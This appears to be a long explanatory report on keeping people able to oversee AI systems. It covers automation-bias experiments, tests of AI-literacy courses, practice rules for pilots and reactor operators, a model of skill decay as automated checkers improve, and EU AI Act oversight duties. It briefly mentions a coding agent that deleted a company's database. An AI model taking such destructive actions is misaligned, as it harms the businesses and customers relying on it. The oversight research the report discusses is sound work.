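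In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that the system was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The statements are equivalent, but students who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the system's mistakes when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced this carry-over. The third added a group that had no AI support. Participants who received the warning and used the AI made more errors than this group, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

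A company can add such a sentence to a screen in an afternoon and has little reason not to. But the participants were classifying coloured dots, and the unaided samples came right after the assisted ones, so the experiments are a poor guide to what clerks would do after reading the same sentence every day for a year.

Practice in judging output helped more in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. They learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, checked the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, with a suggested prompt for each. The pupils did not know that half of the prompts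 left out information the chatbot needed.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among pupils who hadn't. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. The workshop group also judged better whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. Both groups accepted good prompts about equally often, so the workshop hadn't just made pupils more suspicious. A company would hope for the same results from a course on finding errors.

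The workshop took place during school hours, so Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable. The classes may have differed in other ways, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. The researchers call for longer studies, because a test after two days can't show how much pupils would remember after a term. Adults checking their employer's system under time pressure may also react differently from pupils who have 90 minutes for six problems.

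Another approach is to teach people where a particular system tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, ask which kinds of failure are worth teaching, and use two measures for any group of similar cases:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all the system's errors}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{correct results in the group}}$$

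Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 24 of its 1,200 daily invoices wrong, and six of the errors are among the day's 30 credit notes. The credit notes have a coverage of 25%, because they contain six of the 24 errors, and an error ratio of 0.25, because six of them are wrong and 24 are correct. If the clerks open all 30, they can find a quarter of the errors in an hour a day, whereas checking every invoice would take forty hours.

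Teaching people where a model fails works only if its errors cluster. Stringham and colleagues studied school mathematics problems and treated a type of problem as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. As models improve, a course has fewer obvious weak spots to teach, and the remaining errors are more spread out. A course may also go out of date when the company switches to a new model.

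An earlier attempt to teach people such patterns did not make them more accurate when a language model helped them answer exam questions. Stringham and colleagues found in a user study that the lessons did help people predict when the model would be wrong, but people and model together were no more accurate. They point out that someone can correctly decide not to trust the model and still be unable to solve the problem. Likewise, a clerk who oversees an agent and has learned that it misreads credit notes also needs to know how to process them.

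Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a change to what doctors see on screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six patients, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating produced by three language models from different developers. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

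This is about half of the loss in the 2025 trial, although the two figures come from different models and doctors. The aid works only while it is on the screen, and it depends on other AI systems. If all three raters make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light stays green, and a doctor who relies on it may look less closely than she would without it.

Researchers also try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, an approach known as cognitive forcing. *Show me the evidence* (2026) contrasts it with helping people understand how reliable a system is. A common version requires people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* suggests that this alone isn't enough. People who read X-rays and then saw the AI's verdict became 13.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was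 wrong, with a loss of 9.6 points among students. The study compared each person's answers before and after the feedback, so it doesn't show whether people would have done worse if they had seen the AI's verdict first.

Even the students would gain on average from such feedback if the AI were right more than about 42% of the time (their 9.6-point loss divided by the sum of that loss and their 13.0-point gain). A manager looking at their overall results would then see an improvement, but not the correct answers the students gave up when the AI was wrong.

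Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) held to their own judgement more firmly. They rated teaching videos and could then revise their ratings after seeing an AI panel's output, which contained planted errors. Where the panel was wrong, they changed only 21% of their ratings, and about a sixth of those changes made the rating worse. But when they had to say whether the panel's output was right, they objected to only 44% of the planted errors. Having their own answer seems to have protected their decisions more than it helped them recognise the system's mistakes. The person responsible for an AI agent has to protect her own decisions and also recognise the agent's mistakes, because an error she fails to report will recur in cases she never sees.

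Deciding first is also expensive. If the wholesaler's clerks had to process every invoice before seeing the agent's version, the company would need its twelve clerks back. It could instead use the method on a random sample of invoices each day.

In most of these experiments, researchers planted errors to test people, not to train them. The French workshop came closest to giving people practice in finding faults. Medical schools are beginning to do something similar. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on the limits of AI and then did an exercise with a chatbot. It also notes that there has been little evaluation of automation bias at this stage of training.

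### Programmes that count participants

Large programmes rarely come with this kind of evidence. Amazon pledged in 2026 to train 50 million people, and the British government is working with technology companies to teach workers AI skills. Targets like Amazon's are for the number of people reached, and organisers can report progress by how many people enrolled, finished or use AI afterwards.

Those figures can all rise while oversight gets worse. Suppose a company enrols 10,000 employees in a course, 6,000 complete it and 4,500 of them then use the company's assistant every week. If the course was like BCG's overview, those 4,500 may write better product descriptions but miss more of the assistant's mistakes. Usage is a particularly weak measure, as Amazon found when its employees ran up token counts to climb a leaderboard. Amazon also sells AI services, so it benefits when a course persuades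 people to use more AI, whether or not they learn to check it. Some laws now require AI literacy, which gives employers another reason to keep lists of completed courses.

Skills tests are more informative than training attendance, but how informative depends on what they test and who sets them. Workera, which sells skills assessments, reported in 2026 that 13% of the people it assessed were accomplished in agentic AI skills (working with AI agents) before training. Workera benefits from low scores before training because they give employers a reason to pay for training and another assessment. The people assessed are also unlikely to be typical of all workers. The figure is relevant to human oversight only if the assessment required people to find faults in an agent's work. Someone can be good at setting up an agent and choosing its tools but fail to notice that it has mistakenly paid a credit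 note.

Asking people how skilled they are is even less useful. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had gone through literacy training rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group did (an average of 55.2 against 51.4), but rated their ability to recognise AI persuasion about the same (5.5 against 5.4). Clerc and colleagues found that the pupils' questionnaire answers didn't reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they did on the problems. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. Most of the researchers work for Google or the Ad Council, but the larger problem is that a survey can't show how many mistakes these people find.

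BCG's experiment is still a good model for a company training programme. It compared people given the AI tool and training with people given only the tool, on work that resembled their jobs, and counted wrong answers. The training overview did badly on this measure, which BCG would not have learned by counting how many consultants watched the videos.

### How to test a course

A company can get a comparison group at almost no cost by choosing at random which employees take the course first, testing everyone after that round, and then training the rest. If employees volunteer instead, the keenest will probably go first, and they may already be better at finding errors.

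The test should plant errors in ordinary work. In Qazi's trials, half of the recommendations contained errors, far more than a clerk using a good system will see, and people who see errors constantly stay alert. The mammogram experiment was more realistic because it began with a run of correct suggestions. Some planted errors should differ from those in the course, or the test will measure only whether people remember the examples. The test should also include small errors, because the experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest.

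The company then has to record how many correct results people reject. The same experts objected to 10% of the panel's correct output. If a clerk with the same error rates checked 200 payments, two of them wrong, she would on average catch about one of the wrong payments and query about 20 correct ones. A course that raised her catch rate only by making her more suspicious would lead her to query many more correct payments, as in Gan and Gan's model, and her employer would soon tell her to stop querying so many.

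The company should also record whether people who noticed a problem corrected the payment and reported the pattern. A test without the AI, like the one for fallback staff, can show whether people have started making the system's errors themselves, as participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments did.

Finally, the company should repeat the test after several months, because none of the trials described here shows that a gain lasts that long. If the gain fades, staff need regular practice, as airline pilots do, and the company should budget for that before deciding how many people to keep. It should also repeat the test when it gets a new version of the AI system, which may make errors the course did not cover.

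This requires fewer people than one might think. Suppose a course raises the share of planted errors that people catch from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator who gives each person one planted error needs a group of about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

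trained people and a second group of the same size without training. Amazon could therefore test a course with fewer than 800 of its 50 million participants, or a few more to allow for those who drop out before the repeat test. The wholesaler can't do this with three clerks. It can ask the seller of a course for such results, though, and if the seller can offer only completion rates and satisfied customers, the wholesaler should plan its staffing as if the course will not help the clerks catch errors.

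## Practice requirements for airline pilots and reactor operators

Skills taught in a course fade if the job never requires them. Airlines and nuclear power stations faced this problem long before offices did, because machines took over much of their routine flying and control. Regulators in both industries now require recent practice. In the US, an airline pilot who hasn't landed an aircraft recently may not fly for the airline, and a reactor operator who has worked too few shifts may not return to the controls unsupervised.

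### What pilots lose when the autopilot flies

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. It cited a rise in manual handling errors and argued that continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce manual flying skills. A joint government and industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year. Gan and Gan recount this history and summarise the research on pilots' skills in their paper on maintaining people's ability to check automated work.

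In a simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Such pilots can still hold the aircraft steady but have more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of its position and planning the next step. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed earlier research and likewise found that people lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones. This is a concern for offices, because checking an invoice or a tax report depends almost entirely on thinking and accuracy.

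Manual skills also fade without practice. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach, in which the pilot flies by hand towards the runway, following instrument signals. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. As with the Polish endoscopists, long experience did not guarantee good performance. However, the study did not assign the amount of practice at random. A short-haul pilot may land several times a day and a long-haul pilot only a few times a month, and their jobs differ in other ways that could affect test performance.

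According to Gan and Gan, section 121.439 of the US aviation regulations bars airline pilots from serving on a type of aircraft unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type within the preceding 90 days. An airline can check this from its flight records. But take-offs and landings mostly exercise manual skills, and Casner's results suggest that pilots are more likely to lose cognitive skills. Pilots also go through regular simulator checks, which can cover a wider range of skills.

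The FAA's advice on flying by hand was not backed by such a count. In 2016 the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, reported that the FAA had no way of making sure that pilots trained in automation could still fly well by hand, and was not well placed to find out how often they did so. Three years after giving the advice, the FAA could not tell whether it had made any difference. A manager who encourages clerks to "do a few by hand now and then" will have the same problem, because busy clerks will drop the manual work first and no record will show it.

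### What the rules require of reactor operators

Reactor operators in the US need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Conditions of licenses*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires an operator at a power reactor to perform the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours of shift work in the position she will fill, under the direction of a licensed colleague, before she resumes the job. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers. A plant representative must then certify that her qualifications are current.

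Seven 8-hour shifts are roughly a tenth of a full-time quarter, so an operator with a regular post will meet the minimum through normal work. The rule mainly affects people who hold a licence but have moved to other work. The wholesaler's nine clerks would be in this position if the company transferred them to other departments and counted on calling them back. A returning operator also needs the tour and the handovers because she may have kept her skill but not know which pumps are under repair this week, much as Endsley and Kiris's participants didn't know what state their task was in when the expert system failed.

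Operators of reactors that don't produce power, such as those at universities, need four hours per quarter to stay active and six supervised hours to return. The same regulator requires 56 hours per quarter at power reactors, presumably because they are more complex and can do more harm.

Licensed operators must also complete a requalification programme, which the eCFR sets out. Each programme lasts at most two years, and the next one follows promptly. It includes a comprehensive written examination and annual operating tests. The operating test draws on a list of tasks that covers every step of an intervention, including recognising alarms, interpreting instrument readings, working the controls in an emergency and keeping the reactor cool afterwards. Operators must also show that they can work as part of the control-room team. If an operator fails, the NRC may require proof that she has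 completed more training before she returns to duty.

Between tests, operators practise from a list of 27 operations and failures. They do 12 of them every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They do the other 15 every two years, including stuck control rods, a failed nuclear instrument and the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction. Many operators will never face some of these failures on shift, so they practise them on a simulator. A power station can replace the list with its own programme if the NRC approves it and it is based on a systematic analysis of the job. The minimum number of shifts and the annual test still apply.

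Regulators took a long time to trust simulated practice. Industry and the public once pointed to problems with simulator technology and to how few plants had their own simulator (Federal Register, 2001). From 1987 every operating test had to include a simulator and a walk through the plant, but licence applicants still had to carry out five significant control operations on the real reactor. After twelve years of successful simulator use, NRC (1999) staff judged that a simulator that faithfully copied a particular plant could replace the real one for these operations, and the rules now allow it. The plant must test its simulator throughout the simulator's life and correct the differences it finds. When applicants use the simulator in place of the real reactor, its model must also match the plant's most recent load of fuel.

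These rules may soon change. In May 2025, a presidential order gave the NRC 18 months to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations. The NRC's February slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), show that it planned to propose changes to the operator rules in April. Its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a list updated in March, moved the date to June. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the regulator proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, which would apply to existing plants. Two proposals on the NRC's list fit that description, but only one would amend the operator rules, so it is unclear whether operators will keep their present practice requirements.

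According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC is itself losing staff faster than normal, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks". A practice rule is less useful if the regulator lacks people who can judge whether a test was hard enough.

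A regulation also shows only what a regulator thinks is needed. Gan and Gan point out that the records from medicine, aviation and nuclear power don't establish whether a change in practice affects how well people later detect errors unaided, or how long it takes to restore that ability. Nobody has compared otherwise similar plants with and without the seven-shift requirement, and such a trial would be hard to get approved.

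### Why a better checker leaves less skill in reserve

Bainbridge described how operators lose skill when automation takes away their practice. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argue that a well-run company may choose to let this happen. The managers in their mathematical model foresee that skill will fade and bear the full cost of missed errors, yet they pay for less practice as their automated checker improves.

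In the model, people and software look for the same errors, and their evidence adds up. There are three sources of it: what an untrained person would see anyway, worth 0.25 in the illustration, the staff's skill *K*, and the checker's contribution *C*. The share of errors found is

$$\text{detection} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{0.25 + K + C} - 1.645\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and 1.645 fixes the rate of false alarms at 5%. Each extra piece of evidence adds less when there is already a lot of it.

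For a team with a skill of 2, one more unit of skill raises detection from about 44% to 56% with no checker, from 68% to 76% with a weak checker (*C* = 2.25), and from 99.6% to 99.7% with a strong one (*C* = 16). The extra unit costs the same in all three cases, so a manager with a strong checker has little reason to buy it for everyday work. The only other reason to buy it is that the checker may fail.

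Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. In each, the checker stops working after a long period without a failure.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
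| Strong | none | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker keeps a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, its staff find 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that people untrained for the task would find. They catch up quickly because new training in the model takes effect in the next period.

This organisation still does better on average over a long run that includes both working and failed periods. It misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% at the organisation with the weak checker, and its costs are lower. Its weakness appears only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other organisation misses 23.0%. A manager who tracks average accuracy and average cost would report good results on both until the checker stopped working.

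Organisations that bear only part of the harm prepare even less. If an organisation with the medium checker bears 30% of the harm from missed errors, it finds 23% of them when the checker fails, compared with 50% if it bears all the harm. Many companies bear only part of it. When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental firms and their customers bore much of the disruption.

All these figures come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose and call "illustrative, not estimated". The checker is out of action 20% of the time, far more than most companies would tolerate, and an average failure lasts about eight periods. Skill falls by 15% per period without practice or training, and a period has no fixed length. If failures were rarer, the organisations would keep even less skill but would also need it less often. The model leaves out automation bias and assumes that a better checker makes skill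 less useful. Some tools make skill more useful, because it takes an expert to interpret what they find, and better software could then be a reason to invest in people. The direction of the result is plausible for a company whose staff and software look for the same errors, but the 21.5% figure is not a sound basis for planning staffing.

### How large the reserve has to be

The other calculation in the paper doesn't depend on how managers weigh costs. Say a team needs a skill of 1 to do its job without the checker, it loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. A team that starts with exactly 1 has 0.90 left after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it falls short at every decision but the first. To have 1 left after three losses, it must start with

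$$\frac{1}{(1-0.10)^{3}} \approx 1.372$$

This is the 37% margin that a clinic or a company would need in the endoscopist example. The exponent is one less than the training delay, so long delays require large margins. With a delay of eight periods, the team would have to start with about 2.09 times what it needs.

The formula for detection converts skill into the share of errors a team finds, which a manager can test. Suppose the team must always find at least half of the errors, with 5% false alarms. That requires a skill of about 2.46. With these losses and this delay, the team needs 37% more than that on the day the checker fails, or 3.37, which corresponds to finding about 60% of errors in a test. A team that finds exactly 50% on that day would be down to about 41% by the fourth period.

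The margin shrinks if trainees are already on the way, if experienced people can join from elsewhere, or if working without the checker keeps the team's skill from falling further. The last condition seems likely, since checking by hand all day is good practice. The accountants at AccComp recovered their skill by doing the work, but it took about two years, and the firm's figures were wrong for much of that time.

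### What three clerks could practise, and what it would cost

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations copy three parts of the reactor rules by setting a minimum amount of checking without the AI, testing people regularly without it, and requiring anyone who falls below the minimum to return under supervision. The wholesaler could do all three.

If each of the company's three clerks worked seven days per quarter without the agent, the same number as a reactor operator's required 8-hour shifts, together they would process about 2,100 of the quarter's 78,000 invoices by hand. This practice would take 84 working days a year, or about 3.6% of the roughly 2,340 the company saved when nine clerks left. Finding the time would be difficult because the three clerks would lose about a tenth of their hours and their other work would not shrink.

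The clerks should spread these days out rather than do them all in one week. If they take turns, one of them processes invoices by hand about every third working day. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,200 daily documents were credit notes, so a clerk who handles 100 documents would see two or three. If she processes them before looking at the agent's version, she would probably notice within a week or so that the agent pays them as invoices. The practice would then also check the agent's work, which a simulator exercise does not. It would also keep the clerks informed about current disputes and promises to suppliers.

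The clerks need drills for rare problems such as duplicate payments, just as reactor operators need drills for a loss of coolant. The company can copy the invoice system into a test environment, load last month's documents and have the agent make an error that the clerks don't expect. They would have to find the fault, suspend the agent, ask the bank what happens to queued payments and work out which suppliers owe money back. The documents should be recent, for the same reason that a reactor simulator must match the latest load of fuel. Two-year-old invoices will not include the layouts that confused the agent.

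The yearly test could use planted errors, as reactor tests use simulated emergencies. Gan and Gan estimate that with 100 faulty documents and 100 correct ones, a company could tell a team that finds half of the errors unaided from one that finds 90%, but couldn't detect the loss of skill from one period to the next. Checking 200 documents at two minutes each would take a clerk a little under seven hours. A clerk who expects so many errors will be more alert than usual, so the company should also plant a few in her ordinary work.

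The company should also test the agent on the same documents. If it does this regularly, with new cases from current work, a falling score will show that the agent is failing even when it raises no alarm. Such a test would have exposed the problem with the credit notes, provided it included some with the new layout.

Airlines count landings and reactors count shifts, and the company should decide what it wants to count. Landings and shifts are easy to record, but the record shows only that the person was there, and a shift at a steadily running reactor may involve little manual control. A test shows what the person can do on one day. The FAA had neither a count nor a test for manual flying between airports, and the clerks' employer could easily end up without either if it schedules manual days but lets managers cancel them in busy weeks.

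### When practice isn't worth paying for

Office work is less uniform than flying. Every pilot of a given aircraft type needs to land it, so the FAA can write one rule for all of them. The wholesaler's clerks settle disputes, negotiate with suppliers and correct records, and their mix of tasks may change next year. A company has to decide which skills it would need if its AI system failed, and it can easily pick the wrong ones.

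The need can be uneven. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, rose by about 60%, and the conference more than doubled its list of reviewers. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so their average load rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. A combined count of reviewers and area chairs would have hidden this. Similarly, having three well-practised clerks doesn't help if only one person in the company can authorise the bank to reverse a payment.

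Office workers also have no regulator that tests them on the job each year. The company would have to set the test, mark it and act on the result, and the manager responsible may be the one who promised that three clerks were enough. If she marks the test honestly, she could lose the savings from the staff cuts. An outside auditor would reduce this problem, but a small company may not be willing to pay for one.

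The strongest objection is that a company might do better to let the skill go. If a clerk's day costs €200, the manual days cost €16,800 a year. If the agent fails badly once in five years, and practised clerks would avoid €60,000 of damage each time, practice prevents an average of €12,000 of damage a year, which is less than it costs. If the agent fails every two years, practice prevents €30,000 a year and is well worth the cost. Practice breaks even at about one failure every three and a half years. The rules for reactor operators are still worth their cost because a mishandled accident can do enormous damage, while a wholesaler that mishandles its invoices loses money and annoys its suppliers.

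Other safeguards may also be cheaper than maintaining staff skills. Gan and Gan list a second automated check, a delay to the decision, suspension of the service, and outside experts who can arrive in time. If any of these is good enough, the company may need few skilled staff in reserve, or none. For example, the wholesaler might agree with its suppliers that it can pay two weeks late in an emergency. Outside experts are less dependable, because many companies would need the same few consultants in the same week if a widely used AI system developed a fault.

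This reasoning requires the company to know how often its agent will fail, and a company that installed the agent last year has no record from which to estimate that. Gan and Gan instead propose a fixed minimum that doesn't depend on the failure rate, such as finding at least half of the errors at any time the checker might fail. In their illustration, the minimum adds no cost with the weak or medium checker, because those organisations keep enough skill anyway, and adds about 15% to costs with the strong one.

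The wholesaler could also start with practice requirements closer to those for university reactors than to those for power stations. If each clerk worked four hours per quarter without the agent and spent one day a year on the test, the practice and testing would cost about €1,800 a year, so they would not need to prevent much damage to be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether four hours per quarter would keep a clerk's skill from fading, but two or three yearly tests would give the company some idea.

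## Legal duties to keep competent staff: the EU AI Act and rules for financial firms

Unlike US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots, EU law sets no minimum amount of practice for people who oversee AI in an office. The closest equivalent is the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, which requires some companies to put competent people in charge of their AI systems. Banks and other financial firms must also keep important services running when a system fails, whether or not it uses AI.

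The AI Act, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under their own name, and a deployer as whoever uses one in their work. Most duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in an annex, such as recruitment and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Paying invoices is not on the list, so the Act would not require the wholesaler to assign anyone to oversee its agent. Nor would it normally require this for coding agents like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan must assign someone.

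### Duties of the supplier and of the company that uses the system

Providers have to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do with the system they receive:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
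- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The list covers noticing a fault, understanding it and stopping the system, but not restoring the work. A credit agent that has stopped making decisions is arguably in a safe state, even if thousands of applications are waiting for someone to read them.

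Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the system. It must also report serious incidents immediately. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a credit agent that unlawfully discriminated against women could cause one without injuring anybody.

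A bank can end up with both sets of duties. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, a company that uses a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of that system. If a bank buys an ordinary AI agent and instructs it to assess loan applicants, the bank has to make sure that people can oversee the agent. The original supplier must help by sharing documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will presumably include this restriction in their terms.

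The bank can't avoid these duties by having an employee sign each decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the European Commission's guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Otherwise, companies could avoid the oversight rules by adding an overseer, even one who did very little.

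### How the Omnibus weakened the duty to train staff

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to nearly every company that uses AI at work, including the wholesaler. The original wording, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July.

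Under the wording introduced by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The lawmakers explain in the introduction to the amendment that companies had told them strict duties did not suit every kind of business, and that data suggested the burden fell particularly on smaller ones. The Commission and the member states must now help companies comply, for instance by publishing examples of how to do so.

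Since the change, a regulator can mainly ask what an employer did to teach its staff, rather than whether they knew enough, as it could before. The employer still has to consider what its staff already know and how they use the system, so showing everyone the same video might not satisfy a strict regulator. But a company whose course made people worse at catching errors, as a prompting overview may have done at BCG, could probably still show that it complied.

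Companies need no certificates, standard courses or AI officer, and no authority checks their training in advance, according to *AI literacy* by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). The agency advises companies to record the type, content and length of each measure and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it causes harm. It also recommends that they regularly evaluate whether the training met its goals. Companies could do this by planting errors for staff to find.

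### Start dates and fines

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used for the purposes listed in the annex, which include credit decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Some systems may never come under these duties. If a high-risk system was already in use before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) So a bank that installs a credit agent in November 2027 could have no duties under Article 26 a year later, while a competitor that installs the same agent in January 2028 would have them. Dismissing loan officers probably doesn't change the system's design, so it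 would not bring the older agent under the Act. Replacing the underlying model might, but the text doesn't settle this, and banks will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for a deployer that breaches Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to providers that breach their main duties, including oversight by design. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", companies slightly above that size. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small lender with a turnover of €100 million could face up to €3 million.

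Article 99 does not list AI literacy among the duties that carry these fines, so the penalty for neglecting it depends on each country's law, which may provide only for a warning. The Omnibus makes an exception for companies that the EU's AI Office supervises, mainly those that build a system on their own general-purpose model. The AI Office can fine them for breaching any part of the Act that applies to them. An AI developer that neglects its staff's training could therefore face a larger fine than a bank that does the same.

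### A bank with 36 loan officers left

A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 applications for loans and credit cards a day. It used to have 200 officers, who each decided 50. An AI agent now decides 85% of the applications and passes the other 1,500 to the 36 officers the bank has kept. They can handle 1,800 a day, so they have time to look at about 300 of the agent's 8,500 decisions. Suppose it is 2028 and the full rules apply to the agent.

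Dismissing 164 people does not in itself break the Act. The duty most at risk is to assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 36 officers may be excellent at judging difficult applications but know little about how the agent fails. If they must also clear their own 1,500 cases by the evening, a regulator could argue that they lack support, because support includes enough time to oversee the agent. A bank's lawyer would answer that Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. No court has decided the question.

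Regulators would need evidence, and according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible but not whether they can do the job. The Act doesn't list better records, but a regulator could ask the bank for these:

| Step | Relevant duty | Useful evidence |
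|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | Monitor the system | How many of the agent's decisions officers review, how long they take, and how many planted errors they catch |
| Understanding it | Competence and training | Results of officers assessing applications without the agent, before and after the job cuts |
| Stopping the system | Authority, and the duty to suspend | Who can suspend the agent on each shift, and the record of a drill |
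| Restoring the work | None in Articles 14 and 26 | A calculation of how many applications the staff can decide by hand |

The bank must keep the agent's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Six months of logs is enough to investigate one bad week, but may not be enough to show that the time officers spent on each review fell from nine minutes in 2028 to three in 2030. The bank would therefore benefit from keeping yearly summaries.

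The bank would also have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and send the results to the authority. The assessment has to describe how people will oversee the agent and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank must update any part of this description that it considers out of date. So a bank that described a team of 200 and later cut it to 36 should have to revise the description, although the bank itself decides whether anything relevant has changed.

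A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law is treated as having met the AI Act's duty to monitor the system. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the quality of the monitoring then depends on rules that lawmakers mostly wrote without AI agents in mind. The bank must still assign competent overseers under the Act.

### No staffing ratio and no repeat test

The Act sets no ratio of overseers to decisions. It sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. For credit, recruitment and the other listed purposes, one overseer for 8,500 decisions a day could be legal if she had the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

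The Act also requires competence but does not say how or how often a company should measure it. A loan officer who qualified in 2020 and has since mostly approved the agent's suggestions might still formally count as competent. The Act has no equivalent of the reactor operators' annual test, so staff can lose their skills over years without anyone breaking an obvious rule.

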